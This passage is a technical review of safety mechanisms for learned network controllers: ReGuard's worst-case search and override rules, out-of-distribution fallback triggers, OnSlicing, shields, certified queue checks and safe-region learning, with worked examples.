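On the workloads that ReGuard found, Park's completion times were on average 43.5% worse than the reference, and 203.8% worse in the most extreme case. The average gap was 7.05% on the workloads found by the best of four competing search methods. On ReGuard's workloads, Park sent 76.3% of the jobs to a single slow server, compared with 5.6% on ordinary workloads, while at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions.

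One learned rule marks a state as risky when four conditions hold: the new job is small, the slow server has extra load, a certain fast server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job, and the load across the cluster is uneven. Further rules determine which servers Park may use. If Park's choice is not among them, ReGuard replaces it with the permitted server that Park's network ranks highest. In all other states, ReGuard keeps Park's choice. For controllers with a continuous action, ReGuard moves the action up or down by a small fixed step.

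The first round of rules removed 79.1% of the gap on test workloads that the rule learner had not used. It also reduced the small gap on ordinary workloads by 36.1%, whereas retraining Park on hard scenarios widened that gap by up to 81.1%. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controller and relearned all the rules from the accumulated data. In this experiment, the average gap fell from 33.45% to 6.16% after the first round, 3.21% after the second and 2.43% after the third.

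The first round did about as well on the other two controllers, removing 85.0% of the gap for the video agent Pensieve and 80.0% for Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data. Sage's average gap was 63.8%. In one scenario with occasional packet loss, its throughput was 94% lower than a conventional algorithm's because it slowed down sharply after each loss.

The rules transferred unevenly to workloads found by two of the competing methods, removing 68.2% of Park's gap on one set and 36.0% on the other. Park may not be worth protecting, since it was 0.29% behind the reference even on ordinary workloads. An operator who could run the least-completion-time rule would apparently have had little reason to use Park. The simulation has no radio link, deadlines or service classes, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about an offloading scheduler.

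### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem behind ReGuard relates the scenario it finds to the true worst case:

regret of the scenario found ≥ worst possible regret − ε − δ

ε is how far the search falls short of the highest regret it could have measured. δ is how far the heuristics fall short of the best reference policy in the worst scenario.

Suppose the search finds the slow server, with a regret of 0.85 s. If the simulator is accurate, the policy can lose at least 0.85 s. Rearranging the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.85 + ε + δ on the worst regret. If ε were at most 0.1 and δ at most 0.05, no scenario could have a regret above 1 s. But Hè and colleagues give no values for ε and δ, and ε is hard to estimate without already knowing the worst scenario.

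The theorem therefore certifies how badly a controller can do, but it puts no upper bound on the harm that remains after protection. The final gap of 2.43% for Park means only that, after three rounds, the search could find nothing worse.

### Handing control to a simpler policy

ReGuard's rules respond to states that resemble known failures. A more general safeguard monitors the policy for signs of unfamiliar conditions and then hands control to a fallback, a trusted simple policy. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Pensieve, with a fallback that chooses the video quality from the amount of video already buffered. They compared three warning signals:

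- **Unfamiliar inputs:** a one-class support vector machine learns the region that contains most of the training data, and checks whether recent network speeds fall outside it.
- **Disagreement between policies:** five agents train on the same data from different starting weights, and the signal is how much their action probabilities differ.
- **Disagreement between value estimates:** five networks learn to predict the future reward of one agent, and the signal is how much their predictions differ.

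The system switches only after several warnings in a row, so that one odd measurement does not trigger a switch. Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three protected versions did equally well in the training conditions, where they did better than the fallback but worse than Pensieve alone because some switches were unnecessary.

They then tested 30 combinations of mismatched training and test data. Pensieve alone usually did worse than the fallback, and sometimes worse than choosing at random. All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. The check for unfamiliar inputs gave the best average and worst-case results, and it trained in under 8 s, compared with about eight hours for each agent in the group of five.

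Disagreement between policies was the weakest signal, scoring below random choice on average. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the agents learn different but equally good policies and so disagree even in training conditions. The threshold then has to be high, which makes the system miss real problems.

These signals need training data but no model of the network, and they do not measure whether a decision is right. Suppose the phone's policy was trained at a quiet site with at most six tasks waiting, and the fallback is to run every task on the phone. At a busy site with twelve tasks waiting, a check for unfamiliar queue lengths triggers the fallback and saves 0.35 s. The check also triggers the fallback with seven tasks waiting, although offloading would take only 0.85 s. If the server slows to half its speed with six tasks waiting, the check does not trigger because the queue length is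 familiar, so the phone offloads and waits 1.45 s.

### OnSlicing: a fallback during live training

A fallback matters most when an agent trains on a live network, because the agent tries random actions. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) trained one agent for each of three slices on a small 4G and 5G testbed. The slices were for augmented reality, video streaming and remote control. Each agent set its slice's radio, transport and computing resources 96 times per simulated day and tried to use as little as possible.

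The cost of each decision is the slice's shortfall from its promised performance, so a video slice that delivers 20 frames per second instead of 30 has a cost of 0.33. The average cost over the day must stay below 5%, which limits the total over 96 decisions to 4.8. The fallback rule looks up the smallest allocation that met the requirement at each traffic level in earlier measurements. The agents first learned to imitate this rule, then trained live with an adjustable penalty on the cost.

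Before each decision, a second neural network predicts the cost that the rule would add if it ran for the rest of the day. The rule takes over until the end of the day if

cost so far + μ + η × σ ≥ 4.8

where μ is the predicted cost, σ its standard deviation and η a setting for caution. Suppose a slice has used 3.0 of its allowance and the rule would add 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With η = 2 the sum is exactly 4.8, so the rule takes over. Without the uncertainty term, the sum would be 4.2 and the agent would carry on, leaving only 0.6 to absorb its own mistakes and any error in the prediction.

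The table gives the averages over the live training phase. A violation means that a slice exceeded its allowance.

| Version | Resource use | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on the prediction | 29.1% | 0.06% |
| Switch once the allowance is used up | 30.8% | 0.33% |
| Never switch | 29.6% | 2.94% |
| Switch on the prediction, with strong noise added to it | 52.9% | 1.03% |

The rule alone used 52.2% of the resources and had no violations. With a noisy prediction, the system used as much as the rule and still had more violations than the version that switched too late, so an unreliable trigger can cancel the whole benefit of learning.

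After training, the agents used 20.2% of the resources without violations. OnRL, an earlier learning method that also has a backup rule, used 23.1% and had 15.4% violations on the same testbed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OnRL's weaker handling of constraints, poor coordination between agents and random initial weights, so a backup rule alone does not make a learner safe.

The violation figures cover whole days, so they can hide shorter lapses. In one example, the video slice's performance dropped suddenly and the rule took over late. OnSlicing also excludes the steps where the rule is in control from the agent's training data, so the agent probably gets little experience with slices close to their limit.

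### Fallbacks with a guarantee, and shields

The rule in OnSlicing was a good fallback because it had worked in tests. In a stricter design called Simplex, engineers use a model of the system to compute a fallback and a region of states that the system provably never leaves while the fallback is in control. The learned policy runs inside a smaller part of that region, and the fallback takes over at the edge of that part. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes this design and proposes a smoother way to combine the two policies, in which random exploration fades near the boundary.

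A shield leaves the policy in control and blocks only the actions that could lead to a breach of a formal rule, now or later. Suppose the rule for the edge server is that no more than eight tasks may be waiting at any decision. Between two decisions by the phone, other devices send at most one task and the server finishes at least one. If the phone offloads with *q* tasks waiting, the queue at the next decision is at most

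q + 1 + 1 − 1 = q + 1

The shield allows offloading with up to seven tasks waiting and blocks it at eight. If the other devices can send two tasks between decisions, the queue can grow even when the phone offloads nothing, so no shield on the phone can enforce the rule.

A shield requires information about what can happen in the worst case, though not arrival probabilities. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) lists shielding among the methods that give formal guarantees in a running system but require partial knowledge of its dynamics. Like the safety layers used in training, a shield can fail when the server slows down.

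### Certifying the action that the network carries out

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, place a similar check between a controller and the queues of a network device. The check applies to the action that the device carries out, so it does not matter whether the controller is a neural network or a badly written rule. The operator sets a cap on the backlog of each traffic class. In each time step, the device must remove at least

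current backlog + largest possible arrivals − cap

from that class's queue. Suppose the link can send 10 Mbit per step. Video calls have 6 Mbit waiting, up to 3 Mbit more may arrive, and the cap is 5 Mbit, so the device must send at least 4 Mbit of video calls. Bulk downloads are far below their cap. If the policy proposes 1 Mbit for calls and 9 Mbit for downloads, the check replaces this with the closest permitted action, 4 Mbit and 6 Mbit.

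The check relies on several facts about the network:

- **Backlog:** reports may be late, so the check uses an upper bound. If a report from two steps ago showed 4 Mbit, and in each step up to 3 Mbit can arrive and at least 2 Mbit leave, the backlog is now at most 6 Mbit.
- **Arrivals:** the limit comes from traffic contracts or from a high percentile of recent traffic plus a margin. With the 99th percentile, no margin and steps of 1 ms, traffic would exceed the limit about ten times a second.
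- **Service:** a real scheduler may deliver only part of what the check requests. If it reliably delivers 80%, the check has to request 5 Mbit for video calls to be sure of sending 4 Mbit.

Sometimes no action satisfies every limit, for example if video calls need 12 Mbit on a 10 Mbit link. The check then reports that its guarantee does not apply and chooses an action that keeps the shortfall small. If the operator allows it to discard packets, it can still keep the backlog under the cap, but users lose data.

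In a simulator, the check barely changed the results of sensible controllers and greatly reduced the longest delays under a controller that starved one traffic class. The computation took 0.04 ms on average for 64 queues and 0.34 ms for 512. Bilal and colleagues have not yet tested the check on a real scheduler, so they still have to assume what share of the requested service one would deliver.

### Learning which settings are safe

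When nobody can state such limits in advance, an operator can try to learn them from the network. Hammar and colleagues do this for a cloud radio network, in which the software of several base stations runs on shared servers. They assume a known causal graph, which for their testbed of four base stations has 220 variables and 367 links. The method first uses monitoring records to estimate how likely each setting is to meet the service requirements. It then tries new settings that it already considers safe, preferring those whose effects are most uncertain relative to their cost.

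Hammar and colleagues collected 168 hours of records and used the method to learn two kinds of setting. The first was the difference in load at which a busy cell hands a user to its neighbour. The records covered the whole range of this threshold, so the method needed almost no unsafe trials and learned about ten times as efficiently as a version without the causal graph. The second was each component's processor share, which could range from 0.3 to 3 cores. The records covered only 0.6 to 1 core, so the method needed several unsafe trials and the graph made little difference.

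These tests used a weak standard of safety. A setting counted as safe if it met the requirements with a probability of at least 80%, and the method aimed for 70% confidence that every setting in its estimated region was safe. Most service agreements would need much higher values. The guarantee also assumes that the network does not change. In a simulated edge system, the method made about 20 unsafe trials under growing load, compared with six under stable load.

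Hammar and colleagues plan to use the learned region to restrict automatic controllers, but they have not yet tested this with a learned scheduler.

### Late, needless and harmful overrides

Any trigger has to balance late switches against needless ones. Suppose the edge server has slowed to half its speed and the phone finds eight tasks waiting each time. Each wrong decision wastes 0.85 s, so a trigger that waits for three abnormal delays in a row wastes about 2.6 s before it switches, compared with 0.85 s for a trigger that reacts to the first. But if 5% of delays look abnormal on a healthy server, independently of one another, the faster trigger switches needlessly about once every 20 tasks and the slower one about once every 8,000. On a real radio link, abnormal delays tend to cluster, so the slower trigger would raise more false alarms than this.

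The methods make different errors. ReGuard abstains unless a rule applies, so it is likely to miss failures that its search did not find. The check for unfamiliar inputs intervenes even when the policy would handle them well. A shield or certified check also blocks many harmless actions if its limits are cautious, and loses its guarantee if they are optimistic.

Switching away from the policy at the right moment still does harm if the fallback is worse. In RLScale-Bench, a monitor that switched from the PPO agent to the standard rule on the unfamiliar bursty traffic would have more than doubled the violations. Running every task on the device can also be a bad fallback, though it looks like the safest one for the phone. In Tang and Wong's simulation, no device can keep up on its own, so all 50 would start dropping tasks if they fell back at once.

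Operators therefore need to test the fallback under the conditions that trigger it. ReGuard's search treats the controller as a black box, so it could also look for the worst cases of the fallback alone, or of the policy, trigger and fallback together.
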